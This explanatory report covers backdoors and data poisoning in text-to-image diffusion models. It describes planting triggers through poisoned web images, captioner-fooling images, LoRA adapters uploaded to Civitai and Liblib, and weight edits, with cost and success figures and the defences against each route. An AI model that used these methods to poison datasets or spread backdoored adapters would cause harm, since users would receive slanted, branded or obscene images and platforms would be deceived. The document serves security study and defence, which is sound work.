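# Poisoned image generators: whether they cause misuse or reputational harm in practice, and who is responsible

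## What is a backdoor in an image generator?

A backdoor in an image generator is a hidden behaviour that someone has built into the model and that appears only under a condition they chose. Security researchers call this condition the trigger. In a text-to-image generator, which makes pictures from written descriptions (prompts), the trigger is usually something in the prompt, such as a word, a pair of words, or a character from another alphabet that looks just like a Latin letter. The resulting output is called the payload, and it might be a company's logo, a change in the sex or skin colour of the person shown, or a sexually explicit image. On other prompts the model works much as expected, so someone who tests it before adopting it will normally notice nothing.

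The best-known way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Some poisoning creates no backdoor and only makes the model worse at something, such as drawing dogs, without a trigger. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers set during training) can also plant a backdoor by changing them directly, without poisoning any data. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes one such method, EvilEdit, which needs no training data and changes only a small number of weights.

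### From prompt to picture

Most of the generators that backdoor researchers have studied are diffusion models. Training starts from captioned pictures. The training program mixes random noise into a picture, and the network has to predict that noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the noise gets heavier. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise, averaged over many pictures, captions and noise levels. A network that predicts noise well can also run the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise it predicts, and repeats this until a picture is left.

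Stable Diffusion, the open model behind much of the research on backdoors, uses two networks to turn a caption into a picture. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The denoising network then refines noise step by step into a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the two networks are linked by cross-attention, which lets each location in the emerging picture draw on the most relevant parts of the prompt. Where an animal is forming, for example, the vector for "dog" has much more influence than the vector for "umbrella". The same textbook puts the denoiser at about 860 million weights and the text encoder at 123 million.

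An attacker can tamper with either network, as researchers showed soon after Stable Diffusion's public release in August 2022. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) altered only the text encoder, so that one unusual character in a prompt produced a different picture. A month later, *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) presented BadDiffusion, which put a backdoor into the denoising process of a model that takes no text. Adding a pair of eyeglasses to the starting noise made the model produce a picture of a cat. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) then presented BadT2I, which put a backdoor into Stable Diffusion's denoiser that was triggered by text in the prompt.

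Newer generators are built differently. The recent model described in *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses a large language model as its text encoder and a transformer that processes text and image tokens together. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, and *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) calls models of this kind largely unexplored in backdoor research. Other systems don't use diffusion and build a picture token by token, much as a language model writes a sentence. Braun, Grebe and colleagues planted the first backdoors in those systems in *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026). Backdoors are therefore possible in more than one design, but a success rate measured on a 2022 model may not apply to a current product.

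### Fine-tuning and adapters

Training a large image model from scratch takes enormous amounts of data and computing, and few organisations do it. Most others fine-tune an existing base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of pictures until it can draw a particular product, face or style.

An adapter can achieve a similar result with far fewer trained weights. The most common kind, the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the base model's weights frozen and adds a small set of weight changes on top (*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, 2026). In the experiments in *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had about 11 million weights, just over 1% of the number in the denoiser. People share adapters on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, and often load several at once. A backdoor can therefore be contained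 in a small file that someone adds to a clean base model.

### How one model learns two behaviours

The usual recipe trains on clean and poisoned examples together. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GoodDiffusion*, write the objective in its standard form:

total loss = (1 − π) × loss on clean data + π × loss on poisoned data

Here, π is the share of training examples that are poisoned, between 0 and 1. The clean examples pair ordinary captions with matching pictures, while the poisoned examples pair captions containing the trigger with pictures of the payload. In one experiment by Braun and colleagues, 100 of 10,000 training pairs were poisoned, so π was 0.01.

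The 1% of poisoned data still affects the model because the two loss terms mostly concern different prompts. If the trigger never occurs in the clean data, the first term doesn't constrain the model's output on triggered prompts. Only the second term does, so the best available prediction for those prompts is the payload, whether π is 0.3 or 0.01. On ordinary prompts, the clean data determine the output. A network with enough capacity can therefore reduce both losses at once by producing the payload only when the trigger is present. A small π mainly means that the network trains on poisoned examples less often.

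The clean term also helps hide the backdoor. Without it, training on the payload would tend to affect all the model's other images. Some attacks make this term stricter. Struppek and colleagues, like Zhai and colleagues, kept a frozen copy of the untampered network and penalised the altered one for departing from it on prompts without the trigger.

A backdoor is harder to build when the triggered prompt closely resembles an ordinary one and the network has few spare weights. Lyu and colleagues trained adapters to draw cars as usual but to draw something else, such as a cat, when an everyday adjective came before the word "car". Plain poisoning with the mixed objective worked only about 5% of the time, because the two goals required conflicting changes to the same few weights. A tailored method that also pushed the trigger's vector towards the vector for "cat" worked 99.8% of the time. Poisoned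 training data therefore does not prove that the finished model has a working backdoor.

The same techniques can also be used legitimately, for example to protect copyright. Qin and colleagues' model produces good pictures only when the input carries the owner's signature, and otherwise returns a warning image.

### The same prompt with and without a trigger

One of the backdoors Zhai and colleagues built replaces dogs with cats. They took captioned pictures of cats, changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. They then trained the model to bring its noise predictions under the false caption closer to those that a frozen, untampered copy made under the true one. They also trained it to match the frozen copy on ordinary pictures of dogs with ordinary captions.

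When a user asks the finished model for a dog sitting in an upturned umbrella, the text encoder turns the words into vectors. The denoiser starts from noise, and cross-attention applies "dog" where the animal is forming and "umbrella" around it. After the last step, the decoder produces an image of a dog in an umbrella, much like the one an untampered model would produce.

A second user types the same request with T in front. The attack didn't change the text encoder, so it encodes the prompt correctly, and its output now reflects T. The denoiser has been trained to respond to that combination with the noise predictions that produce a cat. Early denoising steps set the large shapes and later ones add fur and shadow, so the picture develops into a cat almost from the start. The result is a well-drawn cat in an umbrella. The user sees no error message, and one who had included T by chance would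 probably blame the wrong animal on a poor-quality model.

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classifies payloads into five kinds: replacing an object, adding an object, changing the style, stamping a patch onto the picture, and producing a fixed image that ignores the prompt. The least conspicuous payloads follow the prompt and change only what it left open. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) uses such payloads, for example making a professor a woman or putting a top hat on Einstein.

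### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload. The accidental activation rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it. Both rates need to be compared with those of an untampered model, since such a model also produces some payloads regularly.

Naseh and colleagues made that comparison. They used a pair of ordinary words as the trigger, and the backdoor was meant to activate only when both appeared. They had each model generate 20 pictures for each of 300 varied prompts, and counted how many showed the payload.

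| Payload | Model | Neither word | One word (average) | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor shown as a woman | tampered | 7.0% | 48.8% | 68.5% |
| | untampered | 6.4% | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Chinese person shown as old | tampered | 14.1% | 36.2% | 68.8% |
| | untampered | 12.2% | 27.6% | 43.9% |
| Einstein in a top hat | tampered | 4.5% | 9.9% | 47.4% |
| | untampered | 3.5% | 6.6% | 6.9% |

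The first two attacks have almost the same success rate, 68.5% and 68.8%. But the untampered model already showed an old person in 43.9% of cases, so the second attack added about 25 percentage points, while the first added about 60. The top-hat attack has the lowest success rate of the three but still added more than the attack on age. Success rates for payloads involving age, sex or skin colour therefore need to be compared with the untampered model's baseline. For a payload like a cat in place of a car, the baseline is close to zero, so the success rate is almost enough by itself.

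The middle column shows accidental activation. When a prompt contained only one of the two trigger words, nearly half the pictures from the first tampered model showed a woman, compared with 15.3% from the untampered one. With neither word, there was almost no difference. The measured rate of accidental activation therefore depends heavily on which untriggered prompts the tester picks, and prompts close to the trigger are most likely to activate the backdoor by accident.

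Success rates also vary with the test prompts and with who or what judges the pictures. The attacks by Naseh and colleagues succeeded about 94% of the time on average when a single short prompt was repeated 1,000 times with different starting noise, but 47% to 81% of the time on the varied prompts. Braun and colleagues had an AI classifier and human raters score the same attacks. In one test, with a fast-food logo as the payload, the classifier found the logo in 42% of pictures, while people were sure of it in only 23%. Their reporting is otherwise a good model because it gives the classifier's rates with the trigger (26% to 86%), without it (at most 3.2%) and in the untampered models (zero).

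Neither rate measures some of the damage a backdoor does, because that damage isn't part of the payload. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) examined a text encoder with a backdoor that made pictures black and white when triggered. When a prompt without the trigger asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat, the picture came out in colour. The tampering had distorted how the encoder handled ideas close to the payload.

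### Three things that are not backdoors

Users sometimes get round a safety filter with odd spellings or innocent-sounding descriptions, which exploit a weakness in the model as its makers built it. A backdoor exists only if someone has changed the model beforehand, and it then works for anyone who enters the trigger. The outputs may look identical, so the practical way to distinguish the two is to enter the same prompt into an untampered copy and see whether it responds in the same way.

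A model can pick up a bias from unbalanced training data without an attacker or a trigger, as with the 43.9% in the table. A planted bias can produce exactly the same kind of picture, so one image isn't enough to tell whether the bias was planted. Telling the two apart requires comparing many images with a clean model's output, and outsiders often have no clean model.

Ordinary malware is program code. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when someone loads the file, and that code may steal passwords or install other software. IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images* compares this older kind of backdoor with a newer kind, behaviour trained into the model's weights. A poisoned image model can be free of hostile code. It does the same arithmetic as a clean model with slightly different weights, so a virus scan has nothing to detect.

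### The people involved and the two kinds of harm

Several parties may contribute to a generated image. Data suppliers provide the images and captions, sometimes unwittingly, as when a crawler copies their website. The developer trains and releases the base model. An adapter author adds a style or subject, and a hosting platform stores the files for others to download. The deployer offers the model to the public as an app or service, and the user types the prompt. One company can have several of these roles. For example, a firm that trains its own model and sells access to it is both developer and deployer. The attacker can be any of these parties or an outsider. Naseh and colleagues list a malicious insider, a company acting on its own behalf, someone who publishes an altered model, and someone who posts poisoned images online for crawlers to collect.

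A backdoor can cause harm in two ways. The first is misuse, where a person who knows the trigger uses it to get pictures that the service would otherwise refuse. Zhai and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, giving the example of pornography getting past a filter. The second is when somebody sets off the backdoor unknowingly. The user may receive an obscene or insulting picture, the picture may demean a real person or group, and the company whose name is on the service may be blamed.

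These two aims require different triggers. A misuser needs a string that nobody else will ever type, because anyone who activates the backdoor by chance could expose it. An attacker who wants to reach strangers needs either common words, which is why Naseh and colleagues chose everyday pairs, or a way to slip a rare character into other people's prompts. Struppek and colleagues suggest using a malicious prompt-writing tool to do this. A stranger who types a common trigger word by chance counts towards the attack success rate, not the accidental activation rate, which covers only people who never typed the trigger.

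## How could a backdoor get into a model that people use?

An attacker with little access to a model has little control over the result. Someone who posts pictures on a website has to hope that a crawler collects them, that the developer's filters let them through, and that they still affect the model when mixed with millions of others. An attacker who uploads an adapter controls its weights directly and only has to persuade people to download it.

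### Images left on the web for crawlers

Large base models learn from pictures that automatic programs collect from the web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the training sets of models like Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 at between 500 million and 5 billion scraped images. The people assembling these sets usually remove only pictures with poor or mismatched captions. An attacker therefore needs control of some web pages that the programs visit, but no access to the developer.

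Attackers can also use old web pages, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Public datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of captions and web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a domain's registration lapses, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. They alerted the datasets' maintainers and recommended simple defences, such as publishing a cryptographic hash (a kind of fingerprint) for every picture so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. Hashes don't protect against pictures that were already poisoned when the dataset was compiled.

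Forty thousand pictures may be a significant number even in a set of 400 million. Shan and colleagues argued that an attacker who wants to corrupt one word has to outweigh only the training pictures connected with that word, not the whole set. They counted words in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned pictures, and found that more than 92% of the nouns each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the set. "Dragon", a common word in prompts for the image generator Midjourney, appeared in 0.049% of the captions, or 0.104% when pictures with related words were included.

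A crude form of poison pairs pictures with the wrong captions, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In tests, adding 1,000 of these pairs to an update of 100,000 new pictures made three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, fail on the targeted word more than 90% of the time. But a filter that compares captions with pictures finds most such pairs.

The Nightshade tool hides the mismatch between a picture and its caption. It makes small changes to the pixels of a real dog picture until the part of an image model that converts pictures into numbers gives nearly the same result as it would for a cat. A person still sees a dog with a correct caption. About 100 of these pictures were usually enough to corrupt a model's output for a word, and 50 gave success rates of 70% to 80%.

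The figure of 100 poisoned pictures depends on how much clean data they compete with. At the frequency given above, an update of 100,000 random pictures would include about 100 connected with dragons, so 100 poisoned ones would match them. In the tests with crude poison, a small model trained from scratch was easier to corrupt than the existing models, which had already learned each word from many more clean pictures. But an attack on a model trained from scratch on a very large dataset would probably take far more poison. When Shan and colleagues gave the small model more clean pictures, the amount of poison required rose in proportion, at about 2% of the clean pictures related to the word. For dragons in the whole of LAION-Aesthetic, 2% would be about 12,500 pictures, and a crawler would have to collect all of them. This rough extrapolation suggests that a model with a very large dataset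 is more vulnerable during regular updates than during its original training.

Shan and colleagues tested three standard defenses against Nightshade: removing the pictures on which a clean model made the largest errors, removing those that matched their captions poorly, and replacing every caption with an automatically generated one. None lowered the attack's success rate by more than 6%. Further training on clean data worked slowly. A model trained on 500 poisoned pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on 200,000 clean ones.

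Nightshade spoils a word such as "dog" for everyone who types it, so it is not a backdoor. The damage also spreads to related words such as "puppy" and "husky", and a model with 250 poisoned words draws almost everything badly. A developer who tests a new version before releasing it has a good chance of noticing. A backdoor with a rare trigger would have almost no clean pictures to compete with, but Shan and colleagues note that earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models assumed some control over the training process, and that one of them had to poison half the dataset.

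Artists use Nightshade and a related tool, Glaze, to discourage developers from training on their work without permission. Paradowski (2025), in *Light in the darkness*, reports more than 8.8 million downloads of the two tools, so many altered pictures are probably online already. Anyone can also use the tools to produce examples for training a program that removes the alterations. *LightShed*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, describes such a program. According to the University of Cambridge, where some of its developers work, the program first decides whether a known tool has altered a picture, then reconstructs the alteration using what it learned from public examples, and finally removes it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the network suppresses what the picture shows, amplifies the regular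 patterns left over, and subtracts its estimate of the alteration.

LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. A developer with a similar tool could make Nightshade nearly useless. But if an attacker keeps a new method private, defenders have no examples to train on. The LightShed team shares its code only on request and for research, so other developers would have to build their own version.

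### Images that fool the captioner

Many newer models learn from captions written by a vision-language model, which looks at a picture and describes it, instead of the captions that accompany pictures on the web. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the developers of 13 well-known models prepared their data. Ten had published something about it, and nine of those ten said they used pictures from the internet. Since DALL-E 3 in 2023, every developer that described its captions had used a vision-language model.

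Recaptioning defeats crude poisoning. If an attacker posts a picture of a cat with a caption about dogs, the new caption will describe a cat. Recaptioning also removes any trigger word the attacker put in the original caption, which is a serious obstacle to planting a backdoor from outside.

Wu and colleagues attacked the captioner instead. For example, they slightly changed the pixels in a picture of a statue until the captioner's visual part responded as it would to a cat. The captioner then described a cat, and the image model learned from a picture of a statue with a cat's caption. The basic attack requires getting pictures into the crawl and having a copy of the captioner. A copy is often easy to get, because all the developers in the survey that had adopted captioners since 2023 had chosen public ones, except OpenAI and Google, which used their own. Three public captioners mislabelled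 71% to 73% of the altered pictures from one dataset and 89% to 93% from another.

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pictures and attacked 25 words at once, with 125 mislabelled pictures for each. The poison for each word made up 1% of the set, and the poison for all 25 words made up a quarter of it. The model then failed to draw the requested thing 88% to 98% of the time, compared with 9% for a clean model. With only 25 mislabelled pictures per word, it still failed 58% of the time. They also trained one model from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, of which 2.5% were poison (0.1% for each word), and it failed 97% of the time. All these tests used only pictures that the captioner had already mislabelled, so a real attacker would have to post more pictures than these.

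Commercial captioners were harder to fool. The basic attack worked less than 1% of the time on captioners that the attacker couldn't inspect. A stronger version, tuned against eight public vision models together, made Microsoft Azure's captioner mislabel 42% of the pictures and Google Vertex AI's mislabel 45%. The paper's headline figure of over 73% refers to the next stage, in which Wu and colleagues kept the pictures that had worked and trained an image model on them. An attacker could realistically select pictures this way, since a thousand captions cost $0.60 from Microsoft or $1.50 from Google. Wu and colleagues told both companies about the attack, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. The researchers didn't show that either service captions the training data of any commercial image generator.

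Two simple defences stopped the basic attack. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before captioning cut mislabelling to zero, and a filter for captions that didn't fit their pictures caught all the poisoned data while discarding 5% of the clean data. Both defences failed when the attacker designed the pictures to evade them. Mislabelling rose to 89% despite compression, and the filter caught only 6% of the poisoned data. This stronger attack assumes the attacker knows exactly which defences the developer uses, and an outsider usually won't.

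A stronger cleaning method, which redraws each picture with a diffusion model, kept mislabelling to 1.7%. But it blurred the clean pictures so much that more than a quarter of the dataset fell below the usual quality threshold, and cleaning 50,000 pictures took one graphics card over 26 days. A method that needs less computing has three captioners describe each picture, then chooses among their captions partly at random. It reduced mislabelling to 38%, but the finished model still failed 60% of the time.

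Like Nightshade, this attack stops a word from working but does not plant a backdoor. To plant a hidden trigger this way, an attacker would have to make the captioner write the trigger. That might be possible with a pair of ordinary words, like those Naseh and colleagues used, but it looks much harder with a meaningless string, which a captioner would not otherwise write. Wu and colleagues did not test either kind of trigger.

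### What outsiders don't know about closed models

The survey by Wu and colleagues also shows how little developers disclose. For three of the 13 models, including Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, they could find nothing definite about the training data or the source of the captions. A developer who says only that a model learned from internet pictures leaves out most of what an attacker or an auditor would want to know, including how many of the pictures came from open crawling and how many from licensed collections, how often the company collects new ones, and which filters it applies.

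These details matter for both web routes. Poison posted today will never reach the model if a company crawls the web once and trains for years on the result, but a hundred well-made poisoned pictures might be enough if it updates every few months with fresh ones. Shan and colleagues expect crawlers to miss much of the poison that people post. The largest model that either team trained from scratch used about a million pictures, so nobody outside the companies can say what the same attacks would do to a current commercial generator.

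### Poisoned fine-tuning sets

An attacker can also target fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of pictures than the original training. Shan and colleagues point out that companies such as NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI have trained public models further on their own pictures. Many hobbyists do the same with a few dozen. The attacker has to get pictures into that particular collection, perhaps by publishing a free dataset, working for the contractor who supplies the images, or uploading pictures to a service that trains on its users' uploads.

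The number of poisoned pictures can be very small, although they tend to make up a larger share of the training data than on the open web. Braun and colleagues used a share of 1% in their experiment. Lyu and colleagues used 30% in their adapter experiments and plain poisoning still failed, so the share alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will work.

Someone who fine-tunes a model on a small set of pictures can look at each one, check where it came from, and write a new caption, which removes any trigger the supplier put in the old one. These defences are impractical for the builder of a base model. Visual inspection catches a pasted logo or an obscene picture but not alterations like Nightshade's, so checking the source matters more.

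### Tampered base models

An attacker can avoid other people's data filters by adding a backdoor to an open model and uploading the result under an attractive name. Lyu and colleagues reproduced several of these attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The data-poisoning method of Zhai and colleagues succeeded 75.2% of the time. EvilEdit, which edits the model's weights, succeeded 98.3% of the time after changing about 19 million of them, roughly 2% of the total.

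The hard part for an attacker is getting people to choose the tampered copy over the original. Users can avoid a doctored copy of an official release by downloading it from the original developer and comparing the file's hash with the published one. But many of the models hobbyists prefer are fine-tuned versions made by individuals, such as DreamShaper, which has 1.4 million downloads. The check is much less useful for these, because a matching hash proves only that the file is the one its author uploaded, and users still have to trust the author.

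### Poisoned adapters

Adapters avoid the distribution problem because users expect to download them from strangers. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 868,069 adapters trained on Civitai in a month. The paper, written for the 2026 security conference CCS, tests adapter poisoning in unusual detail with an attack called PoisonLoRA.

The attacker in this study has ordinary consumer hardware and can't tamper with anyone else's training data or model. The attacker plans to copy a popular adapter, preferably a paid one, and offer a free version that looks just as good but contains a backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested four payloads. Two of them, a phishing link and a brand logo, were aimed at strangers and appeared when users typed a common word. The other two, sexual images and bloody images, were for people who wanted them and appeared only in response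 to a secret key.

For the link and the logo, Chen and colleagues trained a new adapter to imitate the original and mixed in pictures with the payload added. Fewer than 20 generated pictures were enough to copy the original, and the work took 17 to 25 minutes. The secret-key versions needed no pictures. They edited the weights of an existing adapter so that the key had the same effect as a banned word, which took 17 seconds. In both cases, they tried to keep the backdoor working when users changed the base model or mixed in other adapters. At each training step, they shifted the weights slightly in the direction that harmed the attack most, then corrected for it.

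The researchers built each backdoor into five popular adapters and made 500 pictures per test. The accidental activation rates below are for prompts that contained the adapter's normal style word but not the trigger, minus the untampered adapter's rate.

| Payload | Trigger | Attack success rate | Accidental activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing link | common word | 86–98% | 2% |
| Brand logo | common word | 91–96% | 0–6% |
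| Sexual images | secret key | 85–99% | 0–6% |
| Bloody images | secret key | 90–100% | 0% |

The trigger word is already associated with the brand, so the logo can appear without an attack. When the prompt contained that word, the base model showed the logo in 13.8% of pictures without an adapter and in 4% to 11% with clean adapters. The attack raised the rate by about 80 percentage points or more.

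Earlier attacks barely worked under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues tested six published methods with a set of 50 pictures, 10 of them poisoned. The resulting adapters never produced the phishing link or the bloody images, and they produced sexual images at most 2% of the time. They produced the logo in 3% to 7% of pictures, no more often than some clean adapters did. Most of these methods were designed for training whole models on much more data, so the comparison shows that they don't transfer to small adapters but is little evidence of how well they work elsewhere.

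The backdoor also survived much of what users do to adapters. Merging two adapters means adding their weight changes together in chosen proportions. In the phishing test, after an equal mix with a clean adapter, the attack still worked on 76% of prompts that contained the trigger alone. When the clean adapter had one and a half times the weight of the poisoned one, the rate fell to 29.4%, but it rose back to 75.2% if the prompt also contained the poisoned adapter's style word, which is how most people would use it. In another test, Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter with a different clean one in each of up to five successive rounds. The logo and the phishing link still appeared every time.

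The backdoor's behavior depended heavily on how strongly the user applied the adapter. At half strength, the phishing link never appeared. Above full strength, it began to appear without the trigger, and for one adapter, accidental activation reached 66% at 1.5 times full strength. A user who experiments with this setting could well notice that something is wrong.

### The trials on Civitai and Liblib

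Chen and colleagues then uploaded poisoned adapters to Civitai and to Liblib, a large Chinese platform. They tried only the logo and the phishing link there, because the platforms' rules forbid tests with sexual or violent pictures. All the uploads passed the platforms' checks, which examine preview pictures and look for copies of existing files. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the platforms inspect the weights for hidden behaviour.

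The adapters also worked in the platforms' own online generators, where Chen and colleagues made 100 pictures for each setting. The success rate was 85% to 100% on Civitai and 77% to 100% on Liblib, depending on the adapter, the base model and the sampler (the procedure that removes noise step by step). The phishing link never appeared without its trigger. The logo did so more often than in the laboratory, in 8% to 27% of pictures across five samplers on each platform.

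The researchers kept every poisoned adapter private and deleted it as soon as the tests ended, so no member of the public received one. The trials show that the upload checks missed these files and the online generators ran them. They can't show what would have happened after weeks of public use, when users might have reported odd results. Chen and colleagues say they don't claim the files would withstand later rescanning, retrospective moderation or user reports.

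The paper mentions "benign-looking variants" of popular adapters that gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. According to a caption in the appendix, those files were in fact harmless, and the researchers deleted them too. The downloads show that a new copy of a popular adapter can gain users within a day, which is part of what an attacker would need.

Chen and colleagues reported the problem to both platforms twice. Both acknowledged the findings, but neither described any detailed plans to fix it.

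MasqLoRA, the tailored method Lyu and colleagues used to turn cars into cats, reached similar success rates. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, it worked 99.6% of the time, compared with 4.9% for plain poisoning. Chen and colleagues found a different way to put a backdoor in a small adapter, and focused on making it survive changes by users.

A user's surest protection is to use adapters only from authors they have reason to trust. A platform could inspect each adapter's weights or run it on many prompts before publishing it. The best existing detector that Chen and colleagues could apply was at most 84% accurate, and 78% accurate on payloads that were new to it.

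### An insider, or the provider itself

Someone who works for the developer can avoid all these obstacles. An employee with access to the training data can add poisoned examples after the filters have run, with whatever captions they like. One who can replace the finished weights can insert a backdoor without poisoned data, as EvilEdit demonstrates. Companies can guard against this as they do against other sabotage, by limiting who can change data and weights, requiring a second person to approve each change, and keeping a record that lets investigators compare the released file with the one that training produced. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company takes these precautions.

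Internal rules won't stop a provider that adds a backdoor deliberately, because the provider controls everything. But it has little need for a backdoor in its own service. If it wants a certain brand to appear, it can add words to users' prompts before the model receives them, which takes less work and is easy to reverse. Hiding the behaviour in the weights makes more sense when the provider gives the model away for others to run on their own computers.

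### Which routes are plausible?

Outsiders could poison a large commercial service's own model through the web, but this is unproven. Experiments suggest a real risk that they could make the model produce the wrong images for particular words, most likely when it is updated with new pictures. To plant a hidden trigger, they would have to get it past the crawler, the filters and usually a captioner, without knowing how any of them work. An insider would have much more direct access, although we can't tell from published experiments how likely an insider attack is. A contractor who supplies fine-tuning data would have more direct access than an outsider but less than an insider.

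Community models are much more exposed. One person with a home computer can make a poisoned adapter in minutes, and two major platforms accepted such files. A tampered base model is also practical, but persuading people to switch to it takes more effort. This attacker would have little reason to poison the open web, which takes more work and gives less control.

Any service that loads files from strangers risks running a backdoor, however large the company is and however carefully it chose its base model. Civitai and Liblib run online generators for large numbers of users, and both ran the poisoned adapters.

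## What would happen to people who set it off without knowing?

Someone who sets off a backdoor by accident has typed an ordinary request and expects an ordinary picture. Researchers have tested four kinds of payload that such a person could receive: pictures slanted in some detail the prompt didn't specify, unrequested logos, obscene or hateful pictures, and near-copies of copyrighted works. People would notice some of these much sooner than others. They may never notice a red tie on a president, but a user who asks for a cat and gets a racist cartoon will probably complain the same day.

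### Slanted pictures

One of the backdoors that Naseh and colleagues built made the image generator draw a bald president in a red tie when the prompt contained both "president" and "writing". They chose it as a harmless stand-in for political propaganda, such as pictures that favour one candidate.

To make the poison, the researchers had GPT-4 write prompts for bald presidents in red ties and had Midjourney draw the pictures. They then deleted any mention of the baldness and the tie from the captions. The captions were still accurate but incomplete, so nearly 80% of the pairs passed the standard filter that compares captions with pictures. It took about 500 attempts to get the 400 poisoned pictures they needed, at a cost of $12 to $18. The published version of the study, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), puts the cost at $10 to $15.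 The higher estimate leaves out the cost of training and of the 800 clean pictures whose captions contained only one of the two trigger words. Those pictures helped the model learn to respond only when both words appeared together.

On varied prompts containing both words, the tampered model drew a bald president in a red tie 64.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the untampered one. A backdoor that made doctors dark-skinned when they were reading had a larger effect, raising the rate from 18.2% to 80.8% in an older version of Stable Diffusion. The backdoor that made Chinese people look old when they were eating had the smallest effect, adding about 25 percentage points. An AI model scored all the pictures, and in a check on 500 of them, it agreed with human raters 97.6% of the time about skin colour and 90.4% about Einstein's top hat.

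The slant also persisted when Naseh and colleagues mixed the 400 poisoned pictures into a training set of 200,000, or 0.2% of the total. The payload still appeared much more often than in the untampered model. Further training on up to 50,000 clean pictures weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

They assume that users will overlook such details as long as the picture matches the prompt. They also expect people to notice a payload that appears nearly every time, so an attacker might prefer a lower rate. They tested neither assumption on users.

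The number of people affected depends on how often people type both trigger words in a prompt. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day and makes one picture for each, and that 1,000 of the prompts contain both "president" and "writing". (These traffic figures are invented.) From those 1,000 prompts, an untampered model would produce about 120 pictures of a bald president in a red tie, and the tampered one about 646. The backdoor would therefore add about 526 slanted pictures a day, or roughly one in every 19,000 the service makes.

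Even 1,000 prompts may be an overestimate. Only 1,005 captions in all of LAION-400M contain both words. Naseh and colleagues also looked for test prompts in two large collections from real users, but found so few with both words that they had GPT-4 write them instead. If the pair were as rare in prompts as it is in LAION-400M's captions, the service would receive about 25 such prompts a day, and the backdoor would add about 13 slanted pictures.

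Accidental activation could affect more people than the trigger does. When a prompt contained "president" but not "writing", the tampered model produced the payload 18.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the untampered one. If 20,000 of the day's prompts were like this, they would add about 2,000 slanted pictures, nearly four times as many as the 1,000 triggered prompts would add. An attacker who wants a wide audience might welcome this, but it also gives testers many more chances to notice the tampering.

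### Logos that nobody asked for

A company could use the same kind of tampering to advertise. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues imagine a business owner who hides a logo in a free collection of high-quality pictures and waits for others to train models on it.

Their program first learns to draw the logo. It then makes small, repeated edits to an existing picture until the logo appears somewhere plausible, such as on a bag, and redraws only that spot in the style of the original. The captions stay the same. In a test, human reviewers rejected only about 1% of the doctored pictures, a rate similar to that for the originals, although they easily spotted logos pasted on at random.

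The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on sets with different shares of doctored pictures, then checked how often the logo appeared in 100 new pictures from varied prompts. The table gives averages for pictures in the general style of Midjourney. The last two columns show results when the logo was tied either to a stock phrase that people often add to prompts, such as "high quality", or to the word "backpack". A dash means they didn't report that combination.

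| Share of training pictures with the logo | No trigger | Stock phrase | "Backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

The version without a trigger is poisoning but not a backdoor, and the attacker must poison a very large share of the training set. Someone who posts pictures on the web couldn't realistically poison 25% of it, but someone who publishes a whole dataset can poison as much of it as they like.

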